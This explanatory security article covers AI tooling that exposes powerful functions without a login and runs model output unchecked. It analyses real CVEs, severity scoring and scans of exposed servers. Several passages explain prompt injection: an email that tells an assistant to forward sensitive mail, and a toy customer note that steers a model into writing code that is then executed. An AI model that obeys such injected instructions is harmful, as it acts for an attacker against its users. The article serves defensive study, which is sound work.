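# Security vulnerabilities in AI tooling: powerful functions open without a login, and model output run without checks

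## What are the two faults, and what must one know to follow them?

AI tooling is the software around an AI model: the programs that load it, answer requests for its output, give it a chat window, connect it to files and databases, and let it act. Much of it is open source, and people run it on laptops, office servers and rented cloud machines. The model only turns input into output, and the tooling does everything else, which can include running code, changing workflows, reading files, calling paid services and occupying an expensive graphics processor (GPU). A function that does things like these is a *capability*.

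Two security faults recur in AI tooling. In *unauthenticated capability access*, a caller can use a capability without proving who they are. In *unvalidated execution of model output*, a program runs or interprets text from a model without a check or confinement suited to untrusted input. The faults have different causes, and a single tool can have both.

### The layers of AI tooling

The inference engine is the lowest layer and does the arithmetic. vLLM, a widely used engine, reads a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from disk, loads them onto the GPU and computes a reply to each prompt. It therefore controls the GPU and has access to the model files on its host, the machine it runs on. A model server manages models for other programs. Ollama, for example, downloads and stores models, loads one when a request arrives and deletes one on command. These layers overlap, since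 vLLM can also answer requests over a network.

Most people use a model through a chat interface. Open WebUI provides a web page for chatting through a server such as Ollama, and stores the accounts, conversations and uploaded documents. Its administrators can also add Python extensions, which run on the server. ComfyUI, a workflow builder, lets users join processing steps into a pipeline for making images or text. Its plugins are also Python programs that run on the host. An agent framework such as LangChain helps developers build agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and carry out actions named in its output. The tools a developer attaches to an agent determine what it can do to its host. They may include a product catalogue search or a command shell, which passes typed instructions to the operating system.

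The remaining layers connect applications to models, tools and data. A gateway such as LiteLLM offers one address for many commercial and local models and forwards each request to the right one. It holds the secret keys for those services, so whoever controls it can spend the owner's money. An MCP server offers tools or data to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. For instance, the MCP project's sample filesystem server reads and writes files in folders its operator chooses.

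In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed the official documentation of 15 tools for running large language models (LLMs) and sorted their endpoints, the web addresses at which a tool accepts requests, into twelve groups by function. One group generates text. Others load and delete models, upload and delete files, start fine-tuning jobs (further training of a model), deploy applications, or manage sessions in Jupyter Notebook, a programming environment in the browser. Some endpoints can run code on the server in certain configurations. Users need these functions, since people install Jupyter to run code and a model server has to load models. But the functions can be exploited if anyone can call them without a login, or if model output reaches them unchecked.

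### Who is calling, and from where

The US standards body NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before granting access to a system. The caller, meaning the person or program making the request, presents a credential such as a password or an API key (a long secret string that a program sends with its requests). Authorization comes afterwards and determines what the caller may do. A tool can authenticate its users correctly and still let all of them do everything. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes security guidance) gives the example of a web application where ordinary users and administrators both log in, but only administrators may perform certain actions.

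These faults matter only if a caller can reach the tool. When a server program starts, it sets its bind address, which determines which of the machine's network addresses it listens on. It also picks a port, a number that separates its traffic from that of other programs. A server that binds to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address or localhost, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A server that binds to 0.0.0.0 listens on all the machine's addresses, so other computers can connect to it too unless a firewall or router blocks them.

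Flask is a Python library for building small web servers. According to an older version of its documentation, the built-in server accepts connections only from its own computer by default, because in debugging mode a user of the application can run arbitrary Python code on that computer. Setting the host to 0.0.0.0 with one command-line option opens the server to the network.

Ollama has a similar arrangement. Hou and colleagues describe its interface as public by default, but Ollama's own documentation gives the default as 127.0.0.1, port 11434, which the OLLAMA_HOST setting can change. The documentation is the better authority on the default, though a given machine may be set up differently. The missing login matters more, because any client that can reach the port can list, run, download and delete models, according to a tutorial by the hosting company centron. The default loopback address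 accepts connections only from the same machine but doesn't check who is connecting, so changing the bind address can make a private tool public without any change to its code.

### Text that becomes action

The most serious result of either fault is remote code execution, in which an outsider makes a computer run code of their choosing. Cloudflare's *What is remote code execution?* explains that the attacker can then steal data or install malicious software. An outsider can also do lesser damage without running their own code, such as by using up a GPU's capacity or deleting a model.

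Python, the language of much AI tooling, has two built-in functions that run text as code. `eval` evaluates a single expression and returns its value. In an example from Real Python's *eval()*, it is given "2 + 2" and returns 4. `exec` runs a series of statements, which may open files, contact other machines or start other programs, and returns no value. An expression passed to `eval` can do the same things by calling functions. The Python documentation gives the same warning for both: "This function executes arbitrary code." Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, the code can use the variables available where the function was called. It also has the program's permissions on the machine.

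A *sink* is security engineers' term for a point where data takes effect, such as a call to `exec`, a command shell, a database that receives a query, or a browser that receives a web page. Text stored in a variable can do harm only once it reaches a sink.

A language model cannot reach a sink by itself. Reiner (2024), in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, stresses that a model takes in text and puts out text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary software has to act on that text for it to have any effect. He concludes that one should examine the connection between the model and the outside software, since people can often manipulate the model itself.

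Attackers usually manipulate a model through prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that makes it follow their instructions. This works because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the application has fetched all arrive as text, and the model cannot reliably tell a command from material it should only read. Splunk's *What Is Prompt Injection?* distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the application, from indirect injection, in which the attacker hides them in outside content that the model later processes. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an indirect case in which a user only asks an assistant to summarise their email, but an incoming message contains instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the message's sender.

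### Two toy programs

The programs below show both faults in a few lines of Python. They use Flask and leave out the routine setup. The line that begins with `@app.post` links a function to a web address, so a request to that address calls the function.

The *job runner* accepts code over the network and runs it:

```python
@app.post("/run")
def run():
    exec(request.json["code"])
    return "done"

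app.run(host="0.0.0.0")
```

The *table assistant* takes a question about a company's orders, has a model write a program to answer it, and runs that program:

```python
@app.post("/ask")
def ask():
    if not password_is_correct(request):
        abort(401)
    table = open("orders.csv").read()
    question = request.json["question"]
    answer = model("Write Python to answer: " + question + table)
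    exec(answer)
    return "done"
```

Here `password_is_correct` stands for a sound login check, `abort(401)` rejects the request, and `model` sends a prompt to a language model and returns its reply.

The job runner executes code for anyone who can reach it because it never checks who is calling. The table assistant runs whatever the model returns as if a trusted programmer had written it.

The job runner contains no model. It works as its author intended, and a company might well want such a service for its own engineers. The table assistant has a working login, which blocks questions from strangers. But suppose the company's customers can add a delivery note to an order, and one of them writes instructions to the model in that note. The note is saved in `orders.csv`. Some days later, an employee logs in and asks for the month's total, and the program includes the note in the prompt.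 If the model follows the instructions, it writes the code the customer asked for and the program runs it with `exec`, though the customer never logged in. Even without an attacker, the model can misinterpret a question and write code that overwrites the file.

### How flaws are recorded

A flaw reported in a published product usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, made up of a year and a number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2024-6982 identifies the flaw Reiner found in LoLLMs, an interface for running various models, where a calculator function passed an expression from the model to `eval`. CVE identifiers are for flaws in products, so an operator who makes the dangerous mistake of opening a sound but login-free tool to the internet does not get a CVE for that installation.

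MITRE, a non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of mistake. The job runner is a plain case of CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function. The table assistant would fall under CWE-94, code injection, although CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output, seems the obvious choice. The guidance in MITRE's *CWE-1426* directs analysts to the older CWE-94 when a program feeds a model's output directly into a component that parses and executes code. The record would then look the same as one for a program with no model in it.

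In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) object to this loss of information. They studied security advisories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The advisories list the affected package and versions, a severity rating, CWE entries and, where there is one, a CVE identifier, but no field records whether a model played a part. One of their examples, a flaw in a package called spacy-llm, is labelled CWE-94. They accept that the label is correct for the defect in the code, but it omits the route they think an attacker would take to reach that defect, through prompts and model-generated content.

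Severity has its own scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and those from 9.0 as critical. Version 3.1 assigns a fixed weight to each of an analyst's judgements about a flaw. Where the damage stays within the security boundary of the vulnerable component, the calculation is:

```
exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction
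impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))
```

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each with a weight of 0.56 at its worst. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal. An attacker can reach the job runner over a network (0.85) without difficulty (0.77), and needs no account (0.85) or action by anyone else (0.85). Exploitability is 3.89 and impact is 5.87, for a score of 9.8. If an attacker with an ordinary account misuses the table assistant, the weight for privileges drops to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. The customer with the delivery note needs no account but has to wait for an employee to ask a question. That condition also has a weight of 0.62, so the score is the same. An analyst who rated the attack as complex because the model may not comply would score it 7.5.

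The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to whole applications, whereas CWE describes defects in code. Two entries in the 2025 edition are relevant to the table assistant. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers insufficient validation and handling of a model's output before other components receive it. Its first example is output that goes straight into a system shell or a function such as `exec` or `eval`. Other examples involve database queries, file paths and scripts that a browser runs.

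Excessive agency, the entry with the email example, covers damaging actions that result from unexpected or manipulated output, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. For example, an extension meant for reading documents may also be able to delete them, or an application may delete documents without asking the user to confirm. The table assistant also has excessive agency if its process can alter the orders, since it only needs to read them to answer questions. The job runner doesn't fit naturally anywhere on the list. Strangers exhausting its processor would count as unbounded consumption, the tenth entry, but that describes a result of the missing login rather than the missing login itself.

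A newer edition, released in August 2026, keeps the ten categories, with one renamed, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, but moves excessive agency up to third and improper output handling down to tenth. OWASP (2026) says its contributors drew on thousands of real incidents. The lower rank of improper output handling is weak evidence that programs have stopped running model output unchecked, because an incident like the one with the delivery note could count under either category.

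## Why do AI tools ship with powerful functions that anyone can call?

Outsiders can use the job runner because its author gave it no login and made it listen on all of the machine's network addresses. Real tools become exposed in several ways. Some have no login, and others have one that is off by default. Some run an internal service that ends up on an address outsiders can reach. Others rely on the loopback address to keep outsiders out, but a browser on the same machine can send an outsider's request to that address.

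### No login at all

Langchain-Chatchat is an open-source application that lets users ask a model questions about their own documents. Its agents can use tools, including a calculator and a command shell, and its server has an endpoint that calls any of these tools directly. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-75128* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability tracker, that endpoint has no authentication in any version up to 0.3.1.3.

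A request to the endpoint contains a tool's name and an input. The server looks up the name in its registry, the list of tools available to the program, and calls the matching function with the input. The shell tool's function passes the input to the operating system as a command. Neither the endpoint nor the web application around it checks who sent the request.

The command runs with the permissions of the server process. Docker packages a program with everything it needs into an image and runs it in a container, a partly isolated environment. In the default Docker image, the server runs as root, the account with unrestricted rights. Root in a container doesn't automatically control the host, but it controls everything inside the container, including any documents and service keys there.

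The attacker doesn't need a model for any of this. In normal use, the agent's model picks a tool, and an operator can switch off the shell tool for the agent. But YLChen-007 had already reported on GitHub, in *Remote Code Execution (RCE) through “/tools/call” endpoint*, that the tool still stays in the server-wide registry and the endpoint can call it. YLChen-007 also found that the server may return an error because it fails to convert the tool's output into a reply. The command has already run by then, so an error in the logs doesn't mean that an attempt failed.

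Other parts of the application also work without a login. Tenable's *CVE-2026-30617* covers an openly reachable interface for managing MCP servers, where an outsider can configure a command that the application later runs. NVD's *CVE-2026-7844 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, covers functions that list, retrieve and delete files without authentication. Given three separate records, it is more likely that the developers never planned a login for the server than that someone forgot one check. OffSeq listed no fix for the tool-calling flaw on 20 October 2026 and advised operators to restrict network access to the endpoint.

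### A login that starts switched off

Bifrost is an open-source gateway that routes requests to more than 20 model providers. Its management interface, the endpoints for changing its configuration, has a login that is off by default, as the software security company JFrog notes in *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via a Custom Plugin* (2026).

One management function connects Bifrost to an MCP server. Some MCP servers run elsewhere on a network. Others are small programs that the application starts on its own machine and exchanges text with through standard input and output. The MCP standard calls this arrangement stdio. To set up a stdio server, someone has to give the application a command to run.

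The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) describes how the flaw can be exploited when the login is off. An attacker sends a single request to register a stdio server, with any command they choose. Bifrost starts the command immediately, before the handshake that would show whether the program is an MCP server. The command runs under the gateway's account, so the attacker can also take the API keys the gateway stores for every connected provider. The flaw, CVE-2026-90898, has a severity score of 9.8, the same as the job runner's flaw.

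Exposure depends on how the operator installed Bifrost. The plain program binds its management interface to localhost. The official Docker image binds it to 0.0.0.0, so other machines can reach it if the operator publishes the port, which makes Docker forward traffic from the host to the container. An operator who moves from the plain program to the Docker image can therefore expose the interface without changing any Bifrost settings.

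JFrog had disclosed a related flaw on 6 September 2026. An unauthenticated caller could register a plugin by its web address, and Bifrost would download the file and try to load it as code. The official Docker image was safer because its build cannot load such plugins, so an attacker could only make the server fetch an address. Version 2.0.0 fixed the plugin flaw but still accepted commands through the MCP function. Version 2.1.0 rejects an unauthenticated caller who tries to register a stdio server.

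The Hacker News traces both flaws to the same default. Each fix protects one function, so operators have good reason to turn on the login even after upgrading. JFrog advises anyone who ran an exposed instance without the login to treat it as compromised and replace its keys. Langflow, a workflow builder, had a similar problem because one of its features logged visitors in automatically.

### An internal service on an open address

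Programs that make up one system often communicate over network connections, and their developers may see no need for a login between them. One example is LMCache, which stores intermediate results that a model computes while processing a prompt, so that inference engines such as vLLM can reuse them when the same text appears again. In its multiprocess mode, the cache is a separate server, and the engine's worker processes connect to it through the ZeroMQ messaging library.

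The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains how a message to an LMCache server can run code on it. The server's socket, where it accepts connections, has no authentication. One type of message contains data in pickle, a Python format for turning objects into bytes and back. Pickled data can include code, which Python runs while it rebuilds the object. LMCache unpacks this data while reading the message's arguments, before checking the message's type, so the sender's code runs before any check could reject the message. On the project's official container images, the code runs as root.

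LMCache's server listens only on localhost by default. To share a cache among several machines, an operator has to give the server a routable address, one that other machines can reach. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines, made the server listen on every network interface. JFrog also found this flaw, CVE-2026-105192, and scored it 9.8 for a server on a routable address. It was present from version 0.3.9 (October 2025) through 0.5.5.

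No fix existed when JFrog published its findings on 7 October 2026, but one is now available. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October, version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with the MessagePack data format and accepts only listed types of data. It also binds the example deployments to localhost and no longer runs the containers as root.

OffSeq doesn't mention a login among these changes. Removing pickle stops a message from running code, but it doesn't establish who sent it. On 6 October a GitHub user opened six more reports on LMCache, alleging among other things that a caller without a login could read cached data belonging to different customers. The maintainers had not confirmed these reports when The Hacker News wrote about them. Until they confirm or reject them, the port should be on a private network, even after the upgrade.

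Other inference software has the same design. *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a backup feature in the SGLang engine that unpickles data from an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket on a routable interface. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes the same kind of socket, bound to all interfaces, in ktransformers, another inference tool.

Some of these flaws recur because developers copy code from other projects. BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution* summarises research by Oligo Security, which traced unsafe combinations of ZeroMQ and pickle in several frameworks back to code from Meta's Llama software. A developer who copies working communication code also copies its assumptions about who will connect. The resulting flaws can be hard to recognise as related in a catalogue,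 since OffSeq lists LMCache's under missing authentication and INCIBE lists SGLang's under deserialization (unpacking data into objects).

### A browser on the same machine

Binding each of these services to localhost would stop other machines from connecting directly, but outsiders could sometimes still send instructions through the user's browser. The browser runs scripts from the websites the user visits, and those scripts can try to contact servers on localhost. Because the browser runs on the user's machine, these connections come from the same machine as the server.

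An AI agent can make this worse, as in the case of AutoGen Studio, an open-source web interface for building and testing agents on Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. In June 2026 Microsoft described a chain of weaknesses in a development version and named the technique AutoJack. In its demonstration, a developer runs AutoGen Studio on localhost and, on the same computer, an agent that summarises web pages. The developer gives the agent the address of a malicious page. The agent loads the page in a browser with no visible window, and a script in the page connects to AutoGen Studio, which then opens the calculator on the developer's desktop. An attacker could have chosen a harmful program instead.

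In this demonstration, the model opens a page and summarises it, as its user asked. An attacker could use prompt injection to steer an agent to the page, but once the browser has loaded it, the script carries out the rest of the attack.

The attack on AutoGen Studio relied on three weaknesses. One was in how it checked connections over WebSocket, a channel that stays open so that both sides can send messages. A browser normally lets a web page open a WebSocket to another site and sends an Origin header naming the site the page came from, so the server has to decide whether to accept the connection. AutoGen Studio accepted only origins on localhost. This check should stop a malicious page in a person's browser, but Microsoft reports that the page in the agent's browser got through because the agent was itself on localhost.

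This explanation is hard to follow. The Origin header depends on where the page came from, not on which machine runs the browser, so a page from an outside site should fail the check in either browser. Microsoft doesn't explain why the two would differ. The weakness is clearer for an agent that can run code, because a program other than a browser can set the header to any value.

The login should have stopped the connection anyway. AutoGen Studio could run without authentication or with a login through GitHub, Microsoft or Google's Firebase. Middleware, which is code that handles requests before they reach their intended functions, enforced the chosen login but skipped the addresses used for WebSockets and MCP. The developers exempted these addresses because this kind of middleware cannot screen WebSocket connections as it screens ordinary requests. They meant the function behind each WebSocket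 to do its own check, but they never added one to the MCP function. Turning on the GitHub login therefore protected the ordinary endpoints but left the MCP connection open.

AutoGen Studio then took a command from the connection's address and ran it to start what should have been an MCP server. It had no list of permitted programs. As in Bifrost, the function has to start programs to be useful, but this is dangerous when an unknown caller supplies the command.

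The maintainers moved the command out of the connection's address, so a WebSocket can now only refer to settings already stored on the server. They also removed the MCP exemption, and the addresses it covered now require the normal login.

Very few people could have been affected. Most users install AutoGen Studio from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the standard public collection of Python packages, and Microsoft says the vulnerable MCP function never appeared in a release there. Only developers who built the program from its main GitHub branch between the arrival of MCP support and the fix had it. One passage of Microsoft's account confuses this by placing the login exemption in the PyPI version. Microsoft's inspection of the published package, version 0.4.2.2, is better evidence, and it found neither the MCP function nor any mention of its address in the 55 Python files.

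A website can also reach a server on loopback through a visitor's browser. In a technique called DNS rebinding, an attacker's website changes the network address behind its own name after a page has loaded, so that the name now leads to 127.0.0.1. The browser still treats both addresses as the same website, so it lets the page's script read the local server's replies. NCC Group, a security company, found in 2024 that such a page could use Ollama's full interface on a visitor's machine, for example to chat with a model or delete it, even though the server was listening on loopback as its developers intended (CVE-2024-28224). Ollama fixed this in version 0.1.29.

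### From one laptop to a shared network

A program on a private laptop seems to have only one user. That person can already open a shell and delete files, so a password on the program's own shell tool appears to protect nothing. Someone also has to create the password, store it and add it to every script and chat interface that connects to the tool. Developers who want newcomers to get a first answer from a model within minutes have a reason to leave that step out. Microsoft, for example, describes AutoGen Studio as a research prototype with defaults chosen for quick experiments.

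This reasoning doesn't hold for containers, because each container normally has its own loopback address. If a server inside a container binds to 127.0.0.1, only programs in that container can connect to it, and the user's browser on the host can't reach it even if the port is published. The packager therefore binds the server to 0.0.0.0. Docker normally publishes a port on all the host's addresses unless the operator names one. Both settings are ordinary ways to make a connection work, but together they can open a tool to the whole office network or, on a rented machine with a public address, to the internet.

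Moving to the cloud also pushes people to open these servers to the network. People who rent GPUs because their laptops lack them no longer sit at the machine that runs the model. They can reach a loopback-only server through an encrypted tunnel, but changing the bind address is easier. Work spread over several machines needs routable addresses anyway, as in LMCache's Kubernetes example. The person who changes the address may not know that the original developer assumed only one user would be on the machine.

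Developers seldom write down why they left out a login, so their reasons must partly be inferred from what their default settings make easy. Ray is an exception because its maintainers publicly defended the decision.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a cluster of machines. AI teams use it to train and serve models. Its job interface, which shares a web server with Ray's dashboard, lets users run commands on the cluster and track their progress. In 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox reported that Ray allowed this for anyone who could connect. The report became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

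Researchers found several other flaws in Ray at about the same time. Anyscale, the company founded by Ray's creators, fixed four of them but refused to treat the open job interface as a flaw. The CVE record includes Anyscale's objection that Ray's documentation restricts its use to a strictly controlled network.

Anyscale's best argument is that Ray is designed to run whatever code its users give it, and it cannot distinguish a training run from a malicious program because both are Python. Anyone allowed to submit a job can therefore already do anything the cluster's account can do. Ray's documentation stated this, warned that anyone with access to certain ports could run arbitrary code, and told operators to isolate the cluster from outside. On this view, the boundary that matters is the network around Ray. Adding a password only to the job interface would not protect Ray's other ports,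 and might lead operators to think the cluster was safe to expose. The dashboard also listened only on localhost by default.

The researchers could accept all of that and still call the result a vulnerability, because an unknown caller could run commands, which is one of the most serious outcomes a flaw can have. A trusted network is also a poor substitute for checking who is calling. A curious colleague, or an attacker who has infected one laptop on the network, gets access to the entire cluster, including its data and cloud credentials. Bishop Fox pointed out that administrators couldn't restrict what individual users could do, for example by letting them only view the dashboard.

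Ray is designed to connect many machines, whereas a notebook program might stay on one laptop. Ray's Kubernetes examples bound the dashboard to all interfaces, which removes the protection of loopback but does not necessarily open the dashboard to the internet. Attackers took over exposed Ray clusters, and Oligo Security argued that the dispute itself did harm, because some scanning tools leave out disputed CVEs and operators who relied on those tools got no warning.

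The two sides disagreed less about Ray's behaviour than about who is responsible when an operator ignores the documentation. Anyscale was right that the function worked as designed and that a login cannot make untrusted code safe to run, but neither point explains why the function needed to accept unknown callers. Jupyter Notebook also exists to run its user's code, and since version 4.3 its server has by default generated a random token at start-up and put it in the link that opens the notebook. The user barely notices this step, which keeps out strangers who find the port but don't have the token. Protecting a whole cluster this way is harder because every machine needs the secret, but that is an engineering problem, not a consequence of Ray's purpose.

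Anyscale conceded some of this in its November 2023 response, accepting that reasonable people could differ and promising to add authentication in a future version as an extra layer of defence. After reports of attacks in 2024, it released a tool that let operators check whether their clusters accepted connections from outside.

Ray added the promised authentication in version 2.52.0, in November 2025. An operator who turns it on gives a shared token to the cluster's machines and users, and Ray rejects requests without it. In that release the feature was off by default, and Anyscale still told operators to keep Ray in a controlled network. The shared token shows only that a caller belongs to the group, so it doesn't provide the separate permissions that Bishop Fox had found missing.

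The same release fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that weakened Anyscale's original position. Ray had tried to block requests from browsers by checking the header in which a browser identifies itself, but scripts in Firefox and Safari could change that header. Combined with DNS rebinding, this let a malicious website submit jobs to Ray on a developer's computer. A developer who followed the advice about networks and kept Ray on localhost could still have run a stranger's code.

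### Ollama's local design

Ollama's developers made much the same choice for a simpler product, meant for one person running models on their own computer. Because Ollama requires no login, programs on the machine can use it as soon as it is installed. By default, it listens only on the loopback address, so other computers can't connect to it.

Leaving out the login is easier to justify for Ollama than for Ray. Ollama's interface has no function for running a caller's commands, so an uninvited caller can do damage but can't get a shell just by requesting one. Many people also run Ollama on a single computer that only they use, so they have no need for a login to separate users.

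But this design is less safe when other machines can reach the tool. Ollama's official Docker image listens on all network interfaces, for the same reason other images do. Ollama's documentation has also included a sample configuration for nginx, a web server that can forward requests to another program. The sample forwards requests to Ollama without asking for a password. Operators can add a password check to the nginx configuration if they know it is missing.

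A missing login also makes other flaws in the program more dangerous. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz found that Ollama failed to check a file path properly when it downloaded a model (CVE-2024-37032). An attacker who could reach the interface could make Ollama download a malicious model description from their own server and use it to write files elsewhere on the machine. In the Docker image, where Ollama ran as root and listened on every network interface, Wiz could use this to run code remotely. Ollama corrected the path check in version 0.1.34, but the interface still had no login.

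## How many AI services are open to the internet, and what do attackers do with them?

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to count the Ollama servers and other AI tools that outsiders can reach over the internet. Their totals for Ollama range from about 1,100 to 175,000, partly because the internet is hard to search completely and partly because the groups counted different things.

### The census of April 2025

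Hou and colleagues made the broadest count. They used FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet-connected machines and services, to look for the 15 tools whose endpoints they had sorted into twelve groups. They recognised each tool by features such as its page title and usual port. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of them, almost half, followed by Open WebUI with 37,242.

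In this count, a service is an address and port where something looks like one of the tools. Services aren't necessarily separate machines, since 6,206 of them shared one domain name and two IP addresses. More than 210,000 had no valid domain name, so visitors could usually reach them only by IP address.

The researchers then checked whether the services would answer a stranger. Testing all of them would have put a heavy load on other people's machines, so they drew a sample for each tool, large enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Their sample sizes match the standard formula, which starts with the number needed for an unlimited population and reduces it for a smaller one:

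```
n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.16
n  = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)
```

N is the number of services found, 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the share at which an estimate is least certain. The formula gives 384 for Ollama. For Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models, N is only 365, and the formula gives 188.

They sent requests without credentials to endpoints from the tools' documentation, which listed 158 in all. They left out AnythingLLM and FastAPI because installations of these two differ too much to compare. The other 13 gave these results:

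| Tool | What it is | Found | Sampled | Answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llamafile | Model and engine in one file | 39 | 36 | 29 | 80.6% |
| Ollama | Model server | 155,423 | 384 | 309 | 80.5% |
| Gradio | Library for web demos | 9,729 | 370 | 60 | 16.2% |
| Jupyter Notebook | Programming environment | 24,531 | 379 | 53 | 14.0% |
| ComfyUI | Workflow builder | 15,219 | 375 | 42 | 11.2% |
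| llama.cpp | Inference engine | 4,234 | 353 | 36 | 10.2% |
| GPT4All | Inference engine | 2,572 | 335 | 13 | 3.9% |
| vLLM | Inference engine | 6,077 | 362 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Jan | Chat interface | 28,445 | 380 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Text Generation Web UI | Chat interface | 2,051 | 324 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Ray Serve | Model server | 365 | 188 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | 37,242 | 381 | 2 | 0.5% |
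| NextChat | Chat interface | 25,883 | 379 | 1 | 0.3% |

Multiplying the share of each tool's sampled services that answered by the number found gives roughly 133,000 services that would have answered. About 94% of these are Ollama servers, so any single total for "open AI services" mostly counts Ollama. The smallest shares are imprecise. Ray Serve's is based on one reply, and another sample could easily have produced none or three.

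### What an answer proves

"Found" means something at an address looks like a known tool, and "answered" means it replied to a request without credentials. Neither shows that the service is exploitable, meaning an outsider could do damage through it.

A service that is open to the internet does not necessarily let strangers use its powerful functions. Jupyter Notebook exists to run code, and the census found 53 open notebooks among 379, but the only endpoint that replied was the one that reports version information. None of the 13 endpoints for managing sessions or the six for files replied. The census therefore gives no evidence that a stranger could have run code on any of these notebooks, though the version number can help an attacker pick a known flaw to try. For ComfyUI, 42 services answered, and the researchers recorded 12 where an outsider could submit work to the machine.

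About 75% of the sampled Ollama servers replied at the endpoint that lists models, 57% at the one that generates text, and 28% at the one that deletes a model. Hou and colleagues suggest that some operators had partly locked their servers down. Operators can do this by putting a separate program in front of Ollama, which has no setting for closing individual functions. Requests that named a missing model or had the wrong form could also explain the lower figures. The researchers sent only read-only requests, so a reply from the deletion endpoint doesn't show that a stranger could have deleted anything.

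Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, used a stricter test. They checked whether a port was open, then whether the reply matched a particular AI tool, and then whether the tool would reveal its models. They tested 281.9 million devices at the edge of home and business networks and confirmed one open Ollama server. Most of these devices are routers, which seldom run language models, and the researchers warn that the result doesn't show that open model servers are rare elsewhere.

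A service that requires a login can also be exploitable, because a flaw in the program may let an attacker bypass the login. Counting these services requires knowing which version each one runs, which the census didn't establish.

### Intruder's scan and the effect of defaults

Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes a 2026 scan by the security company Intruder. The company searched public logs of the certificates that websites use for encryption, and picked out host names that suggested AI in general or one of several popular tools. This produced just over two million hosts with about one million reachable services. Intruder's figures for four tools are as follows, with the shares worked out from its counts:

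| Tool | Found (more than) | Open | Share | Evidence that it was open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5,200 | 1,652 | 31.8% | A model replied to "Hello" |
| Langflow | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | No login |
| Flowise | 2,650 | 92 | 3.5% | Workflows and prompts were visible |
| Open WebUI | 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% | No login |

Default settings explain the contrast between Ollama and Open WebUI well. Ollama has no login of its own, while Open WebUI asks visitors to sign in unless the operator turns accounts off. Hou and colleagues found the same contrast a year earlier, at 80.5% for Ollama and 0.5% for Open WebUI. They used a different search method, so the gap is unlikely to come from how either study chose its targets.

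Defaults explain less about why the servers are on the internet at all. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, so most operators of these servers took some step that opened them. The differences between the other tools are also weaker evidence about the effect of defaults, because only 25 Langflow installations were open and Intruder used different signs of openness for Langflow and Flowise.

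Intruder's scan selected servers by host name, which leaves out a large part of the internet. A server appears in the certificate logs only if someone obtained a certificate for its name, and about two thirds of the services in the 2025 census had no valid domain name. Operators who register a name and set up encryption may also be more likely to set up a login. Intruder's percentages could therefore be too low for machines in people's homes, and they can't be scaled up to a worldwide total. Marr acknowledges that the scan covers only a small part of what is reachable.

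Intruder's scan found one open Flowise installation that displayed a chatbot business's complete workflows and a list of its stored credentials, though it hid their values. The installation's tools included functions for writing files and interpreting code, which Marr thinks an attacker could probably have used to run code on the server. Intruder didn't try this. On the Ollama servers, 518 of the models passed requests on to commercial services instead of running locally, so a stranger could send questions to a paid service through the operator's server.

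Intruder also checked which versions of one tool, which it doesn't name, were installed. Over 90% of the sampled installations had serious known vulnerabilities. A week later, another flaw that allowed remote code execution had been discovered, and none of the installations was fully patched. A login wouldn't necessarily have protected these installations.

### Why the Ollama counts disagree

Marr says that open Ollama servers are becoming more common and compares Intruder's 31% with 18% in an earlier Cisco study, *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*. That study, published on 1 September 2025, used the search engine Shodan to find 1,139 Ollama servers. Of these, 214 (18.8%) had a working model that answered a simple test question.

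The comparison doesn't support a trend. Cisco reports that the remaining servers were also open to anyone but had no model loaded, so all 1,139 lacked a login. Intruder sent its "Hello" only to servers that had already listed a model without asking for credentials. If Cisco had also left out the servers without models, its figure would have been close to 100% instead of 18.8%. Both percentages measure how often a model replied, not how many Ollama servers have a login. A reply also depends on whether a model was loaded and whether the machine could run it.

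Cisco's total is small because it came from one search engine and one method of recognising Ollama, mostly by its usual port. Censys, which scans the whole internet, reported much larger numbers in the same month. *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives 21,100 hosts in a single day's data, with more than a quarter of the Ollama installations on ports other than the usual one.

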